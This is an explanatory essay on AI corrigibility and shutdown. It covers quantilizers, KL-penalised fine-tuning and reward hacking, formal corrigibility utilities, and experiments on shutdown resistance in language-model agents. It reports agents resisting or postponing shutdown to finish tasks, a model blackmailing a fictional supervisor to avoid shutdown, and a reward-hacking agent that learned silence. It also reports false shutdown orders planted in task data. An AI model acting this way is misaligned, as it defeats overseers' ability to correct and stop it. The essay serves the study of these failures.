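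The same essay objects that a quantilizer gains power only by giving up safety. The cap on each plan's probability applies to excellent plans too. If a person would think of a certain cure one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most one time in ten million. Finding one plan in the top millionth by sampling also takes about a million tries. A reply to the essay says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the people they imitate. On that view, they suit tasks that need plans only slightly better than usual, and the greater danger is that the training data was never safe.

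Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a program controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward, but its true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. A program trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human-controlled runs with the highest flawed reward. They had higher true scores than the maximisers in all three tasks.

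The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. They clearly beat it only on the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01, which left about 38 of the 3,835 runs to learn from. On the other two tasks, a driving problem and video pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied, but the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these were networks trained on a limited sample.

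A quantilizer might also build a maximiser. Handing the task to a maximiser is an excellent plan for an agent that only needs a good enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the ordinary distribution. How unlikely it is depends on whose behaviour the distribution is based on. If people hand such tasks to a powerful optimiser one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so one time in ten, and it has no separate rule against it.

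### Penalising drift from a reference model

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models commonly use a related method. They train the model to earn a high reward, often from another model that predicts human ratings, and penalise it for drifting from a reference model, usually its earlier self. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the objective as

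E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π‖ρ)

Here r is the reward, π is the new model, ρ is the reference and β sets how strongly training favors reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) over outputs a drawn from the new model. The best solution multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

This can amplify a rare bad output far more than a quantilizer would. Suppose the reference produces it one time in a million and the reward model overrates it by γ compared with good outputs. Its probability rises to 0.015 percent when βγ is 5, to 2.2 percent at 10 and to 99.8 percent at 20. Checking the reward model on a sample of typical outputs is unlikely to reveal the error, because the sample will rarely include the bad output.

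Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label outputs that training might come to favour, then correct the reward model before optimising against it. This reduced reward hacking on clinical notes and a sycophancy test, while labelling typical outputs did not. Their theory assumes that the original reward model is already fairly close to the truth, which they say people usually cannot verify.

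A KL limit also restricts only an average, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become. With q = 0.01, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely, so the quantilizer's divergence from the ordinary distribution is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An agent restricted only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.01 percent for the quantilizer.

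*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. If very rare outputs have enormous rewards, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats, but if its reward is a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000. The paper proves that penalties based on Rényi divergence, which increase more sharply when rare outputs become much more likely, prevent unlimited inflation for a broad class of rewards. The quantilizer's cap is the strictest limit in the Rényi family.

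### When the reference is itself a prediction

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit becomes unreliable when the reference is a learned predictor of trusted people. Suppose a person never does X, but the predictor gives X a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person.

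Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person well. Write a longer one that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
2. Each extra bit of code halves a program's starting weight, so the longer program starts with less weight than the original.
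3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no record of the person's conduct can favour one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore still gives some probability to a switch to reward-seeking. The agent can make that switch for a limited total KL cost, however long it then runs.

If the extra code were only 20 bits long, the longer program would have about a millionth of the original's weight, and the switch would take about 14 nats. It takes few nats when the objective and the event are simple to describe.

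More training data barely helps, because it only makes unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

If a quantilizer used the same predictor to choose one whole plan, its cap on each plan's probability would still hold. With q = 0.01, no plan could become more than 100 times as likely as under the predictor, so a plan with a probability of one in a million could reach at most one in ten thousand. But the person might never have carried out that plan, and the cap doesn't limit how much the predictor's probabilities differ from the person's.

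### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which they used as both the reference and a simulated student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the agent's budget, but staying silent used little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats moved toward the same behavior, with moderate success.

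A budget of 10 nats lets an agent reliably do something the reference does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the untrained reference over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

The problem persisted in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token, the unit of text that a model produces. Silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the amount per token.

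The experiment supports the claim that training can easily redirect a learned reference towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking in general is simple enough for this to happen, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far weaker than the leading models of 2026 and is not the ideal predictor that the theorem assumes.

### Asking for help, and later results

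Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the reference, following a principle they call "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new reference gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, it gets 0, and the agent cannot take it under any finite KL limit. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of the explanations is true, an agent that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to the person's actual behaviour.

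Nobody can yet compute such a reference for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one when a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss the explanation that matters. Requests for help do become rare over time.

On LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* works only until people want something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps towards it. Another commenter replied that if one can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, one can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method limits superhuman performance, and aim for results that are "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

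*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary KL penalties. Staying close to a weak reference policy limits what the agent can achieve, but loosening the penalty lets it exploit errors in the reward. One alternative is to use a more cautious reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the penalty became unnecessary.

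These experiments measure the typical quality of a model's answers, so they reveal little about one-in-a-million disasters. But they suggest that divergence alone is a poor measure of how much harm optimisation has done. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a method that periodically resets the reference to the current model. In theory, k stages of this training have the same best solution as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. In practice, the learned reward was about the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The paper attributes this difference to the path that training takes.

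## Ranking safety above the task: Nayebi's five-part utility

A quantilizer protects people by limiting its search, which also makes it miss the best plans. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves the search unrestricted and divides the objective into five parts, four for safety and one for the task. He gives the safety parts such large weights that no success at the task can make up for failing one of them. He proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent meets four of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues. In a game with many rounds, the best policy also meets the fifth, which concerns successors.

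### The case against a single reward

The proposal starts from a negative result about worlds that contain three things:

1. an off action, after which the agent earns zero forever;
2. a rewiring action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one;
3. disasters to which the reward function wrongly gives a positive value.

The worlds have finitely many states, the agent may not see all of them, and the discount factor is below 1. Nayebi argues that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across these worlds if the agent maximises the discounted sum of that reward.

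Suppose the coffee robot's job gives it a reward of at most 1 per step, its discount factor is 0.9, and rewiring itself gives 2.5 per step. Working forever is then worth at most 10, being off is worth 0, and rewiring is worth 25. The robot therefore resists shutdown whenever it expects any reward, and it abandons its job to rewire itself whenever it can. To show that the robot would cause a disaster, the proof adds a state that gives 1.25 per step, half as much as rewiring, and that the robot can reach only through a disaster. This works only if the robot can't rewire itself, since rewiring would give it more reward.

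In his workshop slides, Nayebi calls the result "basically a formalization of the paperclip maximizer argument". It depends heavily on its assumptions. The model fixes the rewards after shutdown and after rewiring, so designers can't adjust them. It also assumes the agent values the rewired reward at face value. An agent that judged rewiring by its present objective, as Omohundro expects, would see no gain in it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) even proves, under its own definitions, that any basic goal can be turned into a corrigible one.

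Nayebi's alternative, a weighted sum of five parts, is itself a single number. In the version he presented at an AAAI workshop in January 2026, he answers that the gaps between the weights let the safety parts dominate, which avoids the negative result. But an agent that could replace this sum with a constant twice its maximum would still gain by doing so. This problem doesn't arise in the theorems because their game contains no such action. The 2026 version adds some protection by letting designers count any change to the agent's own utilities or weights as an impact.

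### Five parts and their weights

The setting is a variant of Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. The assistant's utility has these parts, in order of priority:

1. *Deference* is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the agent's move doesn't affect the chance that the off switch works, and falls towards −1 the more it does.
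3. *Truth* is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a form of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs, and runs from 0 down to −1.
5. *Task* is the ordinary objective, limited to values between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights must get smaller down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

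α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, the weights 40, 30, 25, 21 and 1 are enough. For the office robot they might give:

| What the robot does | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly, offers to go round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 65.5 |
| Asks honestly, offers to drive over the plant | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 59.3 |
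| Lies to get approval, goes round | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Goes round without asking | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −14.1 |
| Jams the switch, drives over the plant | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −60.8 |

Each row scores higher on the task than the row above it but lower overall. The task can add at most 2 points, and even the smallest impact subtracts 2.1. A lie subtracts 50, of which impact and task together can offset at most 23. Acting without approval subtracts 80, and truth, impact and task together can offset at most 73.

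The conditions include no such margin for the switch. With these weights, disabling the switch lowers utility by 30 and lying lowers it by 50, so an agent forced to choose between them would disable its switch. Designers could restore the intended order by raising the first two weights. The one-round proof doesn't need this, because it assumes that an agent that waits leaves the switch alone.

### What the one-round theorem proves

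Under the theorem, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, and only then does as well as it can at the task. The proof works by replacing any policy's unapproved actions with waiting. In the example, each replacement gains 80 points and loses at most 73, so the original policy was not optimal. Similar replacements rule out lies and avoidable impacts.

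This holds however badly the person judges. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this agent is rewarded for the act of waiting. The theorem doesn't show that the agent obeys the person's answer, because the rules of the game carry out her decision and an agent that has waited has no way to ignore it. The model doesn't cover Carey's faulty robot, which drove around the place where its switch worked.

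### Many rounds and imperfect learning

In practice, a developer would have to train the five parts, and the planner would not be perfect. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact by

(ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total. The Δs are the safety margins, which in the example are 7 for deference, 27 for truth and 0.1 for impact. These make the second bracket about 10.2, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of about 10 percent.

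Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins tenfold, but the errors would also grow tenfold. The bound also depends on the largest error across all possible histories, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error. If the truth part scores a single unusual lie as a true statement, the error is 50 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The many-round theorem is weaker still. It requires each margin to exceed the largest difference all later rounds together could make, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Nayebi says that designers can meet this requirement by raising the weights if the discount factor γ is below a third (the threshold is lower if c is below 1), and by clipping the rewards otherwise. But the impact margin can't exceed α₄, and the weights add up to more than four times α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. An agent that discounts so heavily values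 a reward two steps away at about 1 percent of what it would be worth immediately. The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/9, this factor is more than 400 million over ten rounds.

Nayebi's reply to a reader suggests a better argument. The reader was commenting on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary for non-specialists. They worried that an agent unsure about the future would never get past its first priority, because some tiny difference in the chance of meeting it would always settle the choice. Nayebi answered that the safety parts test only the current step, so waiting gets the full safety score now, whatever happens later. If the full score is available in every round, an agent that breaks a rule can gain only task reward. In the example, that gain is at most 20 points at γ =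 0.9, and an impact weight above 200 outweighs it. The reader accepted that the formalism works, but thought the challenge was to make an actual AI short-sighted about safety in this way.

That argument requires the utility's parts to be exact. The successor requirement also rests on an assumption, because the agent in the many-round game can create a helper only through an action that copies the five utilities into it. Armstrong's robot had no such restriction and built its own helper out of loose parts.

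Nayebi also represents the gradual loss of oversight with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. He proves that if the agent follows the rules, the chance of the meter passing a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Over 100 rounds, this bound still allows a chance of up to 99.6 percent of passing 0.9.

### Accepting correction and being beneficial

A corrigible agent, one that accepts every correction, can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the plan is worth −2 to the person and shutdown is worth −1, but she approves everything. The agent asks her, tells the truth and carries out the plan. Another example describes a beneficial but incorrigible agent, which disables its off switch and does something she likes.

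Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what has to be added. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever the person asks, including any helpers it has made.
- *Vigilance*: it makes sure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse for her, on average, than shutdown, given what she knows.
- *Caution*: shutting it down would not leave her worse off than zero on average, where zero is a neutral outcome.

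Together these guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Her average outcome is therefore at least the value of shutdown, which caution keeps at zero or above.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose continuing is worth 4 to half of its users and −6 to the other half, and shutdown is worth 0. If all three conditions hold, the average value is 2. If the chatbot ignores requests or persuades everyone to stay, the average is −1. Caution rules out a chatbot that makes itself so indispensable that shutdown would be worth −20 to a user. Even a vigilant user would then let it continue at −6, so the average would again be −1.

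A chatbot could also manipulate its users, work out what each of them really wants and shut down in exactly the right cases, whatever they say. The average would again be 2. But if a user's values changed so that she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would fail her. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent must be obedient and ensure vigilance to stay at least as good as shutdown under every such change that leaves people vigilant. This is a reason to want an agent to accept correction even if it currently does good.

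The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant person would let it continue. The definition is also hard to apply, because vigilance and caution both refer to what people really value. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who knew those values could simply have the agent maximise them.

In the one-round game, Nayebi gets the same guarantee by assuming a vigilant person and a cautious world. His many-round version adds little, because it guarantees a benefit only if the lowest expected task utility in any safe round is at least B, the maximum, and even then it allows no error.

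### Checking an agent that someone has altered

Nayebi would hard-code the five parts, but an attacker might overwrite them. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and world, whether the agent will ever break the rules:

1. Suppose that such a checking program exists.
2. Take any computer program P. Build an agent that runs P and does nothing else, except that it disables its off switch if P ever finishes.
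3. This agent breaks the rules if and only if P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Nayebi suspects the result was already folklore. The result rules out a filter that works for every agent, but people can still prove particular agents safe. For example, a robot whose program can't reach the switch may be easy to check.

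Checking becomes feasible if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Nayebi's method simulates the agent many times over that period and estimates how often it breaks a rule, which can be done without revealing a company's model to the verifier. He defines an agent as safe if its chance of a violation within the period is zero, but his test passes any agent whose estimated chance is below a quarter, so an agent that broke a rule in one run out of ten would pass. Even with a stricter threshold, it takes about three million runs without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below one in a million. A hostile agent could also wait until the period is over to break a rule, so he recommends repeating the checks.

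### What the ranking costs

This assistant can always ask without wasting information, because it can send messages. In Garber and colleagues' example of legacy and modern code, the average rises to 2 if the assistant truthfully says which code it has, compared with 1.75 if it sometimes bypasses the person.

The main drawback is how much of the person's time the agent takes up. The deference part doesn't reward the agent for saving that time, so it asks about every action, however trivial, and waits if nobody answers. Carey and Everitt note that their condition also requires constant supervision. Somebody who approves hundreds of requests an hour will probably stop reading them, and the guarantee of benefit depends on her checking them carefully.

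The truth part is exact only because messages in the theorem belong to a formal language with fixed truth conditions. For real language models, Nayebi suggested fact-checking against retrieved documents and tests such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. These methods provide little evidence about whether an agent's account of its own work is true.

Leaving something out also counts as truthful. The office robot could propose the direct route and correctly say that it is faster without mentioning the plant. Nayebi replies that the low-impact part of the utility blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. This protects the plant only if one of the auxiliary measures depends on the plant.

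If every measurable impact outranks the task, the coffee robot in the earlier example of attainable utility preservation does better to propose doing nothing. Even going round the plant changed its abilities by 0.067 on average. The 2026 version's remedy is to ignore impacts below some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would let the robot go round the plant but still penalise driving over it, which has an impact of 0.433. Designers then have to choose the tolerance, and an agent could do a lot of damage in steps that each stay below it.

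### Infinite priority and absolute duties

Enough task reward can outweigh any finite weight on safety. In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that gets a fixed bonus for following a shutdown instruction. If the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 4, obeying beats finishing two tasks but not three, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the robot can no longer tell a good result from a better one, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 5.

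The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. The test for following the instruction must depend on what the person asked for. A robot that learned from examples without the request would learn whichever response was more common, and would always try to cause shutdown or always try to prevent it.

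A strict ranking handles risk badly. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive has some chance of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences of shutting down, for example by keeping a pilot on board when an autopilot may switch off.

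In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington proposes a more general answer. He describes an agent that would rather nobody pressed its button but has a duty not to interfere and another to comply. It calculates how badly each option is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and uses ordinary value to choose between options that round to the same number. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, a 1 percent risk of killing one person counts as zero, while a 1 percent risk of killing a thousand counts as 10.

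By the same rule, the agent could accept a 1 percent risk of blocking its button. If it took a thousand independent risks of that size, it would almost certainly block the button at least once, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance.

The rounding also leads to odd choices. In one of his cases, a man aims a revolver with one loaded chamber out of 100 at a woman. If the first chamber is the loaded one, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many others. If not, it only frightens her. The man would refuse to shoot if he knew which chamber was loaded, whichever it was. But he doesn't know, so he shoots, because the 1 percent risk of killing her rounds to zero. Many theorists regard this pattern as irrational and expect a capable agent to train itself out of it. Barrington replies that training can penalize the risk itself, even when the outcome is good,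 so the agent would gain nothing by changing.

One way to build such an agent is to train two modules, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The maximiser then has an incentive to look for harmful plans that the vetoer misjudges. Barrington accepts that his agents will search for loopholes in their duties and that designers must therefore word the duties precisely. He warns that an AI with a rule against killing might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

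## Shutdown requests to language-model agents: two sets of experiments

Developers don't give today's leading AI agents a utility function. A language-model agent combines a language model with tools, such as a command line, and takes its task from a written prompt. We can't use the theorems on default incentives to predict how often such an agent will resist shutdown, so researchers have tested it directly. One experiment gave agents a chance to interfere with their own shutdown, and a later one asked them to stop in the middle of ordinary programming work.

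### Maths problems with a shutdown partway through

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of the nonprofit Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

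These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the prompt added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

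The legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models became more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. One might have expected the opposite, because the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which normally outrank a user's message.

### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, suggested that the models simply didn't know which instruction came first. Working at Google DeepMind, they built their own version of the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each condition:

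| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No special instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

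The 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance could plausibly return in a modified version of the test.

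Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Without a prior instruction to comply, the reasoning in a third of the failed runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the instruction, there were fewer failures, but 89 percent of them included this reasoning. A comment defending the experiment compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player assumes the announcement is part of the game. The maths problems were easy enough to make the set-up look suspicious, though Schlatter and colleagues had also tried harder ones and found almost no difference.

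Ladish replied in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. He agreed that unclear prompts were part of the problem and that the models probably weren't afraid of dying. But his team's main explanation had been a drive to complete tasks, which the DeepMind experiment was not designed to test. The team also ran the DeepMind prompts on its own set of models, and some still resisted some of the time. He thinks these models usually understood what the user wanted and put the task first anyway.

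We can't use the last condition in the table to distinguish his explanation from confusion. Under either explanation, a model should have no reason to resist once the maths is finished, because shutdown no longer interferes with the task or conflicts with the instruction to do it. The resistance that remained under very clear instructions is better evidence for a task drive, but it was rare or absent in most of the models for which figures are available.

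The coffee robot had no wish to survive when it jammed its switch, so ruling out a survival drive doesn't contradict the theory. A reader put a similar point to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, arguing that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the experimenters answered that a goal from a prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries from one conversation to the next, because the same prompt can also set limits on it. The reader replied that even without a lasting goal, an agent could work out in each new task that staying on is useful. They disagree mainly about whether written limits will keep working as agents become more capable.

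### Thorstad's four reasons for caution

Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that future ones probably will too. He questions the further claim that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons why the maths experiment is weak evidence for it:

- Nothing in the experiment risked a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
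- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the DeepMind experiment.

The point about Grok 4 applies only when models were instructed to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted at similar rates. Thorstad also says that resistance vanished when models learned they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. But the DeepMind team added this detail to raise the stakes, and the instructions had already produced full compliance without it, so the result doesn't show that giving reasons helps.

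His first reason limits what we can infer, whether an agent resists shutdown or complies. An agent that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems might not do so at the cost of many lives, and one that stops when only maths problems are at stake might not stop when it had much more to lose.

Thorstad also discusses a test by Anthropic in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat may not have been a way to finish a task, because most models still resorted to blackmail without an explicit goal in a variant that another reader raised with Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario. Ladish thinks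 the behaviour probably came from the character the model was playing, and doubts that current models have a consistent preference for survival.

### Stop requests during programming work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a way to turn any recorded agent task into a shutdown test. Their co-authors include Thornley, who also proposed training agents to be neutral about how long they run. The method has three steps:

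1. Record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. Cut the recording off at a randomly chosen point.
3. Insert a shutdown request and ask the model under test to respond.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or first check that the request is genuine. The prompt identifies a trusted operator by a digital key, and if the model asks, the test program reports whether that key signed the request. The program blocks any further work on the task but records what the model tries to do.

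Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used six shutdown requests, ranging from a plain "stop now" to news that the task had been cancelled. They tested seven models at ten cut-off points per task and request, for a total of 63,000 tests.

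The models postponed shutdown, refused it or carried on with the task in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench, these made up another 6 percent, and the models stopped in 90.3 percent of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rate there was 8.5 percent, but it stopped in only 71.5 percent of tests.

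More capable models were not consistently worse at stopping. In a smaller test, 19 models received a direct request to stop, with no signature check. The small Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78 percent of 50 tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44 percent, while the company's more capable Opus 5 always stopped.

### Checking who is asking

If an agent obeys any text that looks like a shutdown order, someone can sabotage it by hiding such an order in a file it will read, but if it distrusts every order, it may ignore a real one. Biyani and colleagues measured both failures in runs without the signature check.

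They report that removing the check increased non-compliance for every model on at least one benchmark, and raised Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. But in the runs without the check, they counted every reply that didn't stop as non-compliance, including empty ones. The share of replies that stopped is a fairer comparison. The last column gives the number of times each model stopped for a false request planted in its task data, out of 32:

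| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | Stops for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 91.3% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 84.0% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 89.0% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 |
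| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 96.3% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 |

On this measure too, every model stopped less often on at least one benchmark when run without the check. But some differences are smaller than in the reported non-compliance rates. Without the check, Fable 5's reported non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 0.1 to 3.7 percent, but its stop rate hardly changed. DeepSeek stopped much more often on Terminal-Bench without the check. There were also fewer runs without the check, with one cut-off point per task and request instead of ten.

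A model that obeys real shutdown requests may also obey false ones planted in its task. Gemini, which usually stopped for real requests, also stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen ignored all the false requests, but without the check it also failed to stop for nearly half of the real ones on Terminal-Bench.

A signature gives agents a way to avoid this trade-off. It also gives designers a practical way to specify whose orders count, which they would need to do for a self-driving car with a toddler on board too. But signatures work only if agents check them. GPT-5.6-Sol checked between 7 and 23 percent of requests, depending on the setting, and stopped for almost all of them, so a forged request might well stop it too. Biyani and colleagues did not plant false requests in the runs where agents could check signatures. On the two benchmarks, every completed check confirmed the request, so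 the experiment doesn't show what agents would do if a signature turned out to be false.

### The reasons agents gave

Another AI model sorted the explanations that agents gave when they didn't comply in the main runs:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
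| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Some of these failures look like confusion. Qwen's non-compliance with the plain request to stop reached 18.2 percent on SWE-chat. But in almost half of the classified failures on that request, nearly all of them Qwen's, the agent had agreed to stop but chose the wrong command. When a warning about its computing budget told Kimi to stop, Kimi took it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

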